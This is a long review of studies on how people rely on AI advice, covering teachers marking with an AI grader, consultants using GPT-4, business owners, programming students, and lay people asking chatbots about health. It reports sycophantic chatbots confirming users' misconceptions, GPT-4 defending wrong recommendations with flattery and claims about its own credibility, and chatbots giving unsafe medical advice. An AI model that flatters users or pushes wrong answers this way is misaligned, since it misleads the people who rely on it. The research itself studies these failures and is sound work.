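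But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The AI's perceived ability could widen the gap only if teachers considered it more able than a colleague, yet the paper reports that they rated colleagues as more able in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so someone who had left the harsh mark unchanged may have rated the grader more kindly to justify the decision.

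Teachers may have been especially ready to overrule a harsh colleague, rather than especially impressed by a harsh AI. The ratings fit this explanation better, because teachers thought less of a colleague who marked harshly than of one who marked leniently, but rated the AI about the same either way. Either explanation would produce the same result in the experiment, which compares the AI only with a colleague.

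### Which teachers deferred

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks did not vary significantly with years of teaching. This is little evidence about whether marking skill protects teachers, because with the list they did not have to do the difficult part of the marking themselves. The study also had no comparison group of people who had never taught.

The AI label clearly widened the gap in four groups, by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

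An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. If the second estimate is imprecise, both groups may have responded in the same way. The direct comparisons suggest some differences, but several confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. They also examined nine characteristics, which makes it more likely that one or two would seem important by chance.

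Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is worded less cautiously, stating that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. These may not be three separate findings, since the same teachers could be young, highly educated and confident with technology.

The measure of technological literacy is also only loosely related to knowledge of AI. Teachers rated themselves from −5 to +5, and the median was 4, so many in the less literate half still rated their skills fairly high. A teacher who is good with spreadsheets and video calls could honestly choose 5 without knowing how an AI grader fails.

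### How reliance changes with knowledge of AI

AI literacy usually means the ability to understand how AI works, use it and judge its output critically. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that users with more AI literacy are more likely to check what AI produces, but do not use it less. If so, AI literacy should help people accept fewer errors without making them reject good advice.

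The largest study of this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), found a more complicated pattern. It tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn later gave to West Point cadets. People first decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

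The researchers gave each person an "AI background" score between 0 and 1. It combined their answers to two quiz questions about AI, how much they had heard or read about it, and their experience with programming and AI applications. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top.

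Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something tend to overestimate their ability the most. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are too impressed by it, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

The evidence for the last part of the curve is weaker than the percentages suggest. The paper's coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of people scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the model predicts that reliance on AI rises with knowledge of it. The plain averages peak earlier, at around 0.2. The 16% figure also seems to be for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score, the coefficients give about 19%, close to the figure for people with the least AI background.

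These percentages measure reliance, not accepted errors, because the advice was randomly right or wrong. Some switches fixed a mistake and others introduced one. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, fixes made up about half of these switches for those with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing about AI may help people who are weak at a task choose when to follow its advice, although few people had scores near the top.

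People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed them 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### What made the cadets different

Kahn and colleagues' later comparison of cadets with the public did count accepted errors. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of the easier trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets, after adjusting for other differences. The cadets also had higher AI background scores, averaging 0.41 compared with the public's 0.25.

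The data don't show that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet, their AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Neither did their accuracy in the practice rounds, even though cadets averaged 77% and the public 52%. However, the analysis tested only whether following wrong advice rose or fell steadily with AI background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

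That curve does not explain the cadets' results either. They changed their answers about half as often as the public, even though their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the earlier model's peak, where people should be most ready to follow an AI. The two studies weighted the parts of the score differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests something else about the cadets mattered, such as their military training. They also did the task in 2025, while the public did it in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI mistakes a common topic.

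Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This habit is sensible, but it could not help them here because the researchers made both kinds of adviser right or wrong at random.

The cadets were better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice, but they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4% of trials compared with the public's 45.1%.

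### Overconfidence in work done with AI

People who think they understand AI may also be too confident about what they achieve with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. The participants averaged about 13 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

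Many participants seem not to have looked for mistakes. The researchers classed 145 of them (59%) as relying heavily on the chatbot, based on their descriptions of how they had used it. These participants often pasted in the questions and took the answers without examining them. Participants were only slightly less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 82.

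The participants also completed an AI literacy questionnaire. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores on the problems more (a correlation of .21), although they did no better. A second study with 245 people using ChatGPT found almost the same correlation (.20). In that study, people who rated their understanding more highly were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by their confidence.

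A correlation of .2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and it may have little to do with AI. People who rate their technical understanding generously may rate themselves generously on everything, including their test scores. The second study could have tested this with the 207 participants who worked without AI, but they did not answer the literacy questionnaire.

That group's results are also evidence against the idea that using AI causes the overconfidence. People without AI averaged 9.7 correct answers and thought they had 13.6, an overestimate of 3.9 points. Those with ChatGPT averaged 13.3 and thought they had 17.1, an overestimate of 3.8 points. Both groups could earn extra money for accurate estimates.

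Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that found this among people who overestimated their own competence. People who are confident in their own logic may ignore ChatGPT's right answers, whereas confidence in using ChatGPT may lead them to accept wrong ones. When people estimate their test score after working with AI, the estimate combines both kinds of confidence, so it can't show which mistake they are more likely to make.

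### When knowing about chatbots helps

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In its experiment, 199 people were asked six factual questions, and a chatbot gave them right answers to three and wrong answers to the other three. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the wrong one was Venezuela. People could check the chatbot's answers against any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

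When the chatbot was wrong, people with more chatbot literacy were more accurate. Many people expect AI literacy to protect users in this way, and it makes sense in this task. Few people know offhand whether Colombia or Venezuela has more plant species, but someone who knows that chatbots can state falsehoods fluently has a reason to look it up. However, the researchers did not assign people to different levels of literacy, so those with more chatbot literacy may also have been better educated or better at finding information.

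Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended more on the person than on the answer. Some people checked every answer, even the correct ones, while others never checked. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

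The Greek teachers did not need to look anything up, so knowing that AI makes mistakes could help them only by making them more willing to change a mark. This knowledge is more likely to help with a quiz question that people can answer with a quick search. It helps less when checking takes skill that the user lacks, or when even a skilled user would struggle to find the error. Planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Lahore.

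Lessons in AI literacy have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

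## Consultants, programmers and business owners using language models

Consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend an investment wrote more convincing memos than colleagues who worked without it, but their recommendations were wrong more often. A manager usually can't check a memo by counting right answers, as the Greek teachers could, and looking up a fact or two may not reveal a mistake in the reasoning.

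The evidence about skill is mixed. GPT-4 helped weaker consultants more than stronger ones on tasks it did well, but in a trial with small businesses in Kenya, its advice hurt the weaker businesses and may have helped the stronger ones.

### A case designed to mislead GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, which the experiment used, so it is now mainly useful as evidence of how skilled people behave when an AI is good at some of their work and bad at the rest.

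All the consultants first did a task without AI. About half of them then did up to 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well.

The others had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably choose the wrong brand, even if a consultant pasted in all the material.

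For each kind of work, the researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 together with videos and documents on how to write good prompts. The published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these averages:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
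| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: quality of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the brand case, GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 14 percentage points for consultants without the guide and by about 24 points for those with it. So of the consultants who would have been right on their own, at least one in six got the case wrong with GPT-4 alone, and nearly three in ten with GPT-4 and the guide. The consultants had reason to try hard, since their results could affect their bonuses and their supervisors heard about the best performances.

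The prompting guide slightly improved work on the shoe task, but consultants who had it did worse on the brand case than those with GPT-4 alone. The difference on the brand case could be due to chance (p = .08), but there is no sign that learning to prompt GPT-4 helped anyone notice when it was wrong. Consultants with the guide also finished fastest, so they may have spent less time on the interview notes.

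GPT-4 also made wrong answers more persuasive. The graders did not know which brand was right. They gave memos written without AI an average of 5.3 when the answer was wrong and 6.0 when it was right. GPT-4 raised the score of wrong memos by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7, above the average for right memos written without it. A senior partner who judges memos by whether the argument is coherent could easily prefer the wrong one.

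The brand case is a single example that the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed at it, so it can't show how often consultants would encounter such failures at work.

### Weaker and newer consultants

On the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task gained more from GPT-4 than those in the top half. The gains were 43% and 17% in the 2023 paper, and 31% and 11% in the published version, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026).

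Both pairs of figures compare people's scores when they had GPT-4 with their earlier scores without it, so regression to the mean may exaggerate the gap between the halves, as in the chest X-ray study. GPT-4 clearly helped both halves, though, since the groups that had it scored far higher than the group that didn't.

On the brand case, consultants who got the first task right were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, and those who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to. These differences are averages across all three groups, including the one without AI, so they show that newer consultants did worse on the case but not that GPT-4 misled them more. All the participants were early in their careers, so the experiment provides little evidence about senior partners.

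### How the consultants checked its answers

Some of the same researchers later grouped 244 of the consultants by how they used GPT-4 on the brand case (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*). About 60% worked with it at every stage, breaking the problem into parts and questioning its answers. Another 27% handed over the whole job and changed little or nothing. In this second group, 44% accepted the output without any changes, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

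The remaining 14% did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help. One of them asked how to calculate the growth rate of a market, then did the calculation in Excel.

The consultants who did their own analysis were the most accurate. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that they worked this way partly to avoid relying too much on AI. But the consultants chose their working styles rather than being randomly assigned to them. A consultant who already knows how to solve the case has less reason to hand it to AI, so skill may explain both the working style and the accuracy. The group that did its own analysis also had only about 34 people.

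Candelon and colleagues found that when consultants who worked with GPT-4 throughout a task asked it to check its work, its confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them.

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes an analysis of 72 consultants who challenged GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 usually responded first by adding more statistics to support its recommendation. When consultants pressed further, it apologized and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. Because all 72 consultants challenged the model, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse by not challenging it.

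When a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, the justification comes from the same source as the recommendation and may be persuasive even if the recommendation is wrong. Every consultant also had the interview notes, which they could use to check the recommendation independently.

### Programmers and a chatbot that agrees with them

Programmers can test an AI's code by running it, but code that runs correctly can still be insecure. In an experiment released in 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

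The assistant in that experiment is long out of date, but the problem it exposed is general. A login page that stores passwords unprotected works as well for the person testing it as a safe one. As with a tumour the computer leaves unmarked, nothing on the screen shows the mistake, so the programmer has to know what should be there.

A chatbot can also mislead programmers by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects beginners.

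The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which a program learns to make predictions from examples. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs. One predicted who had a high income, and the other predicted the quality of wines. Each program contained four planted faults. In the income program, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one in the data, and the code did not correct for this.

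The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They then worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Another language model, which had the solutions, picked out any misconception in the student's question and passed it on. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with the student anyway.

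The researchers scored each student's program on new data and calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

Relative improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0% means fixing nothing and 100% means matching the fully repaired program. The 5% average was not significantly better than 0%.

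Most students did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of the 24 saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only differences in things like tone or formatting. The other seven (29%) described something related to agreeableness, such as a chatbot that just confirmed their ideas. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They sensed that they had improved the program less with the sycophantic one, but some blamed how they had asked their questions.

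The students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, and a similar share of their questions to each contained a misconception, but the advice they got back differed. Measuring only how often students followed the chatbot would have shown no effect.

Sycophancy is a particular danger to beginners because they have more mistaken ideas for a chatbot to confirm. It does no harm for a chatbot to agree with an expert who correctly suspects that the data are unbalanced, but a beginner who suspects the wrong fault can spend the whole session on it. One student who did this told the researchers, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Experts would have this advantage even if they were no better at noticing sycophancy, and an expert with a wrong idea could be misled in the same way.

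The experiment included no experts, so it could not test this. Students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but all the students were beginners and their knowledge varied little.

Experience with chatbots may have helped a little. Before and after each session, students rated how sure they were about 12 statements on what was wrong with the program, on a scale from −100 to 100. They scored higher for being confidently right and lower for being confidently wrong. The estimates imply that sycophancy lowered this score by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less and by about 4 among heavier users. The analysis did not adjust for whether heavier users were better at the task in general, which could explain part of the difference. Heavier users were also no more likely to notice the sycophancy.

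The experiment probably exaggerates what students would gain by switching from one everyday chatbot to another. The corrective chatbot had help from a model with access to the solutions, and an ordinary chatbot would not have that help. No group worked without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic one was harmful or merely useless.

### Business advice in Kenya

In the brand case and the faulty programs, researchers knew the right answer, but business owners often have to choose among several reasonable ideas without ever learning which was best. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) examines this situation in a five-month trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom were randomly assigned an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

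The assistant had no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those doing well may have done over 15% better.

Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the consultants' results, because the researchers could compare struggling businesses with and without the assistant. Luck should even out at about the same rate in both groups.

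Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

This points to poor selection, but it doesn't show that all the advice was good, because the same suggestion can suit one business and harm another. Suppose the assistant advises two shops to cut a price from 100 shillings to 90. The first shop pays 70 for the item, so its profit per sale falls from 30 to 20, and it needs to sell 50% more to earn as much as before. The second pays 85, so its profit per sale falls from 15 to 5, and it needs to sell three times as many.

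A struggling owner may also choose a good suggestion but lack the money or staff to carry it out. The trial sorted owners by how well their businesses were doing, which depends on location and savings as well as judgement, so it is weaker evidence about expertise than a test of the owners' skill would be.

The Kenyan results seem to contradict those from the consultants' shoe tasks, in which the weaker half gained more. This may be because a consultant could submit GPT-4's text nearly unchanged and still get a good mark. The Kenyan owners had to pick one of several suggestions and act on it, so their results depended more on their own judgement and resources.

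Two other studies cited in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* are consistent with this explanation. Among customer support workers, mainly the less skilled became more productive with AI. In law school exams, the weakest students benefited enormously while the strongest did worse. In both settings, people can use much of the AI's wording directly. But the studies differ in many other ways, and "weaker" means something different in each, since the bottom half of BCG's consultants would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else.

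### Novices who do worse than the model alone

Novices can also underuse a good model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. For some problems they could use several leading models from 2025, and for others only the internet.

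Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

A novice can do much better with a model than alone, yet still do worse than the model would by itself. Suppose a novice would get 15% of the questions right alone, and a model gets 70% right. The novice cannot tell which of the model's answers are wrong, and replaces a random fifth of them with their own. The novice's accuracy rises to 59%, which is nearly four times as high as before but 11 points below the model's.

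However, the results don't show that rejecting right answers was the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices didn't use the models as well as they could have. Someone who asks a vague question may get a poor answer and accept it, which lowers their score even though they rejected no right answers. Most participants on the written problems were also paid by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, so they had little financial reason to keep trying for a better answer.

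The experiment with students and chatbots provides a clearer example of a novice rejecting good advice. One student believed that a program could not be overfitting, which means learning its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The student ignored the corrective chatbot's explanation that it was overfitting, left the fault in place and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of that explanation. This is only one case, but it shows how a misconception can make a right answer look wrong. Bo and colleagues see it as a sign that people's attachment to an existing belief can outweigh a direct correction.

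Many of the biology novices would have done better if they had always followed the model, but a consultant who did the same on the brand case would probably have recommended the wrong brand. The consultants could have found the mistake by reading the interview notes carefully. The biology novices could search the internet or ask a second model, but they may not have known enough to judge what they found.

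## People without medical training asking chatbots about health

In a British trial, adults who asked a chatbot about a fictional patient's symptoms were less likely to name a plausible cause than adults who used a search engine or their own knowledge. But the same chatbots almost always named a plausible cause when researchers gave them the full description.

Unlike the consultants in the brand case, people asking about their health often have nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with, and may never learn whether it was right. They also ignore many correct suggestions, so over-trust is only part of the problem.

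### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two medical scenarios each, from a set of ten. The scenarios included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants chose one of five next steps, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right next step for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

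The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The trial ran in 2024, and all three models are now well out of date.

| Cases in which a relevant condition was named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
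|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to the technology news site The Decoder. People using the models chose the right next step, such as going to hospital, less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%. Choosing the right next step probably matters more for safety than naming the condition, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

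Averaged across the three models, the chatbot named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but in 69% when a user described the symptoms, and users named one in their final answer in under 34.5%. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

The first drop occurred partly because users left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with a message that lacked necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

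The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In another, a model gave a user in Britain a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two people described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms can also point to meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous even without it. Few people without medical training would know how much the advice depended on that one detail.

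The larger drop came when users chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. When a model suggested a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answers about half the time or more.

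These users were over-relying and under-relying at once, because they kept wrong suggestions and dropped right ones.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. The models' replies were therefore often good enough for a more capable user. But a model playing a patient still has its medical knowledge, even when told to act as if it had none.

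Real patients might do better or worse than the participants, who had to pick out the important symptoms from a page of personal details. Someone with gallstones already knows where it hurts, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to type a careful description.

### Inaccurate answers that read well

A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent and well organized as its right ones, and a lay reader may have to go by how clear and thorough an answer sounds. Two of the Oxford participants seem to have judged answers by how they sounded. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

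Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 non-experts to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model the rest. Physicians had rated each of the model's answers as high or low accuracy.

The non-experts could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but not significantly. Participants also reported a high tendency to follow the inaccurate advice, including by seeking medical attention they did not need.

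Physicians rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source, but this doesn't show that they would have accepted the inaccurate answers.

The doctors' answers may have been easy to match. PsyPost points out that doctors tend to answer on such forums voluntarily, and probably aimed to be useful rather than thorough. A long and tidy AI answer could easily look better than a doctor's quick reply. The participants also reported only what they would do, and had no illness of their own to worry about.

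Lay people did noticeably better in a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*. It showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about five common problems, including heartburn, chest pain and a child's high fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Averaged across the replies, the participants' judgements were:

| | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
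| Accurate replies | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Inaccurate replies | 23% | 19% | 58% |

Only 11% of participants accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Many people have had heartburn or know someone who has, so participants may already have had a rough answer to compare with the chatbot's. If so, everyday experience helps people notice chatbot errors in the same way as professional expertise does, but for far fewer illnesses.

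The survey may overstate how well lay people spot errors. Denecke and Gabarron decided, without a clinician, which replies were inaccurate, and had an AI write those replies deliberately. These deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those a chatbot makes in ordinary use.

The wording of the replies made little difference to whether people would follow them. But participants thought the chatbots sounded confident even when the replies were meant to be tentative, so this result may not contradict the idea that a confident tone misleads people. The survey can't show how people would react to a chatbot that sounded unsure. Health literacy did not predict trust either, but the researchers measured it with a single self-rating, and 95% of participants were at least somewhat confident in their ability to understand health information.

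Experts and non-experts can disagree widely about the same health answers from a chatbot. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues on 94 ChatGPT answers to questions like those people ask to diagnose themselves. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers, including the 31% that both considered correct. This suggests that a user's satisfaction with an answer is poor evidence that it is correct, though the figures don't show which group was more lenient.

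Doctors also need shortcuts for judging AI answers. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

When people ask a chatbot about their health, usually no one else reads the conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examined 15,555 real conversations in four countries of the Global South, points out that any failures are invisible to clinicians, relatives and regulators. By contrast, a radiologist's report goes to another doctor, a consultant's memo goes to a manager, and even people who represent themselves in court have an opponent with a reason to check what they submit.

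In a clinic study, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). At home, without a physician watching, those patients would have had to notice the problems themselves.

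Lay users also get little useful feedback, because most minor illnesses clear up whatever people do. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone with a cold to take leftover antibiotics, and they feel better five days later. They will probably credit the advice, although they would have recovered anyway. The physicians who treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients made the same mistake, even though they saw 60 outcomes.

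Some errors come to light because the patient becomes ill enough to need a hospital and a doctor works out the cause. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. But someone who delays a blood test for six months because a chatbot reassured them may never connect a later diagnosis with that reassurance.

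Many users say they are cautious. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* reports that 23 people wrote in open-ended survey answers that a chatbot should never replace a professional diagnosis. But 19 said that a chatbot had helped them judge how urgent their condition was or whether to seek treatment. A person can sincerely believe that only a doctor should diagnose them and still stay at home on a chatbot's advice that the problem can wait.

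### What people would do otherwise

Whether relying on a chatbot is a mistake depends partly on what people would do otherwise. Suppose 100 people have symptoms that need emergency care. A chatbot correctly sends 60 to hospital and wrongly tells 40 to stay at home, and everyone follows its advice. The number of accepted errors is 40 regardless of the alternative. If only 30 would have gone to hospital without the chatbot, it has doubled the number who get care. If 80 would have gone after calling a nurse instead, 20 fewer people get care because of the chatbot.

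For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that online health information is often fragmented and hard for lay people to evaluate, and that search results can make rare, severe diseases seem more likely than they are. Many people in the Oxford control group used the NHS website, which is an unusually good alternative. Chatbots might compare better in a country without a trusted public source.

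In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group was better at naming conditions but not at choosing what to do, and no group had to rely on its own judgement alone. These results don't fully support the researchers' summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The comparison has also become less clear since 2024, when AI summaries in search results were still uncommon. Someone who searches for a symptom today may read an AI's answer.

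*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* argues that where doctors are scarce, a chatbot is more likely to replace a professional than to supplement one. This makes its errors more dangerous, since no doctor will correct them later, but it also makes its correct advice more valuable, since the alternative may be no care at all.

Even people who can see a clinician may get a more accurate diagnosis from a chatbot. In 384 consultations with simulated patients who had angina or asthma, the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot made the right diagnosis 77.3% of the time, more often than primary care providers in China (UNSW, 2025). But it also recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. A patient who followed all its advice could get the right diagnosis but also pay for tests and take medicines they did not need.

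### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Models have improved greatly since the Oxford trial. The newer studies mostly measure the models' answers rather than users' decisions, so they can't show whether lay users now benefit more from using chatbots.

The best evidence of progress concerns missing details. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either from a doctor's standard list or chosen by the model.

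The researchers compared the chatbot's suggestions with diagnoses clinicians had given some participants. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Their top five suggestions included the right diagnosis about 78% of the time when they asked standard questions and 72% when the model wrote its own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

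A chatbot that asks questions can therefore make up for some of the information users leave out. It may help less when users choose among the model's suggestions, which is where the larger loss occurred in the Oxford trial. A list of five possible diagnoses could even make that choice harder.

The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the chatbot used the information than of whether a patient should choose it over an appointment.

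Other tests had less favourable results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool's advice was not urgent enough. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested five leading models and attributed much of the failure to the exam-like format of the questions. Neither study included lay users, who might miss a correct warning or go to hospital despite false reassurance.

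*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* examined real conversations and found that the high-risk rate rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. With GPT-5.2, the rate fell in India and Nigeria. People may bring more serious problems to a model they consider more capable, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models gave worse advice.

Some medical training may help people get more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. The Oxford participants gained nothing from using a model. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognize the names of diseases they have studied, which may help them choose among a model's suggestions. But the two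 trials used different cases and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from training.

A Chinese trial comes closer to testing newer models with lay users. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes 6,360 participants who first answered without help and then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Their first answers would provide the unaided baseline that the Oxford trial lacked. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

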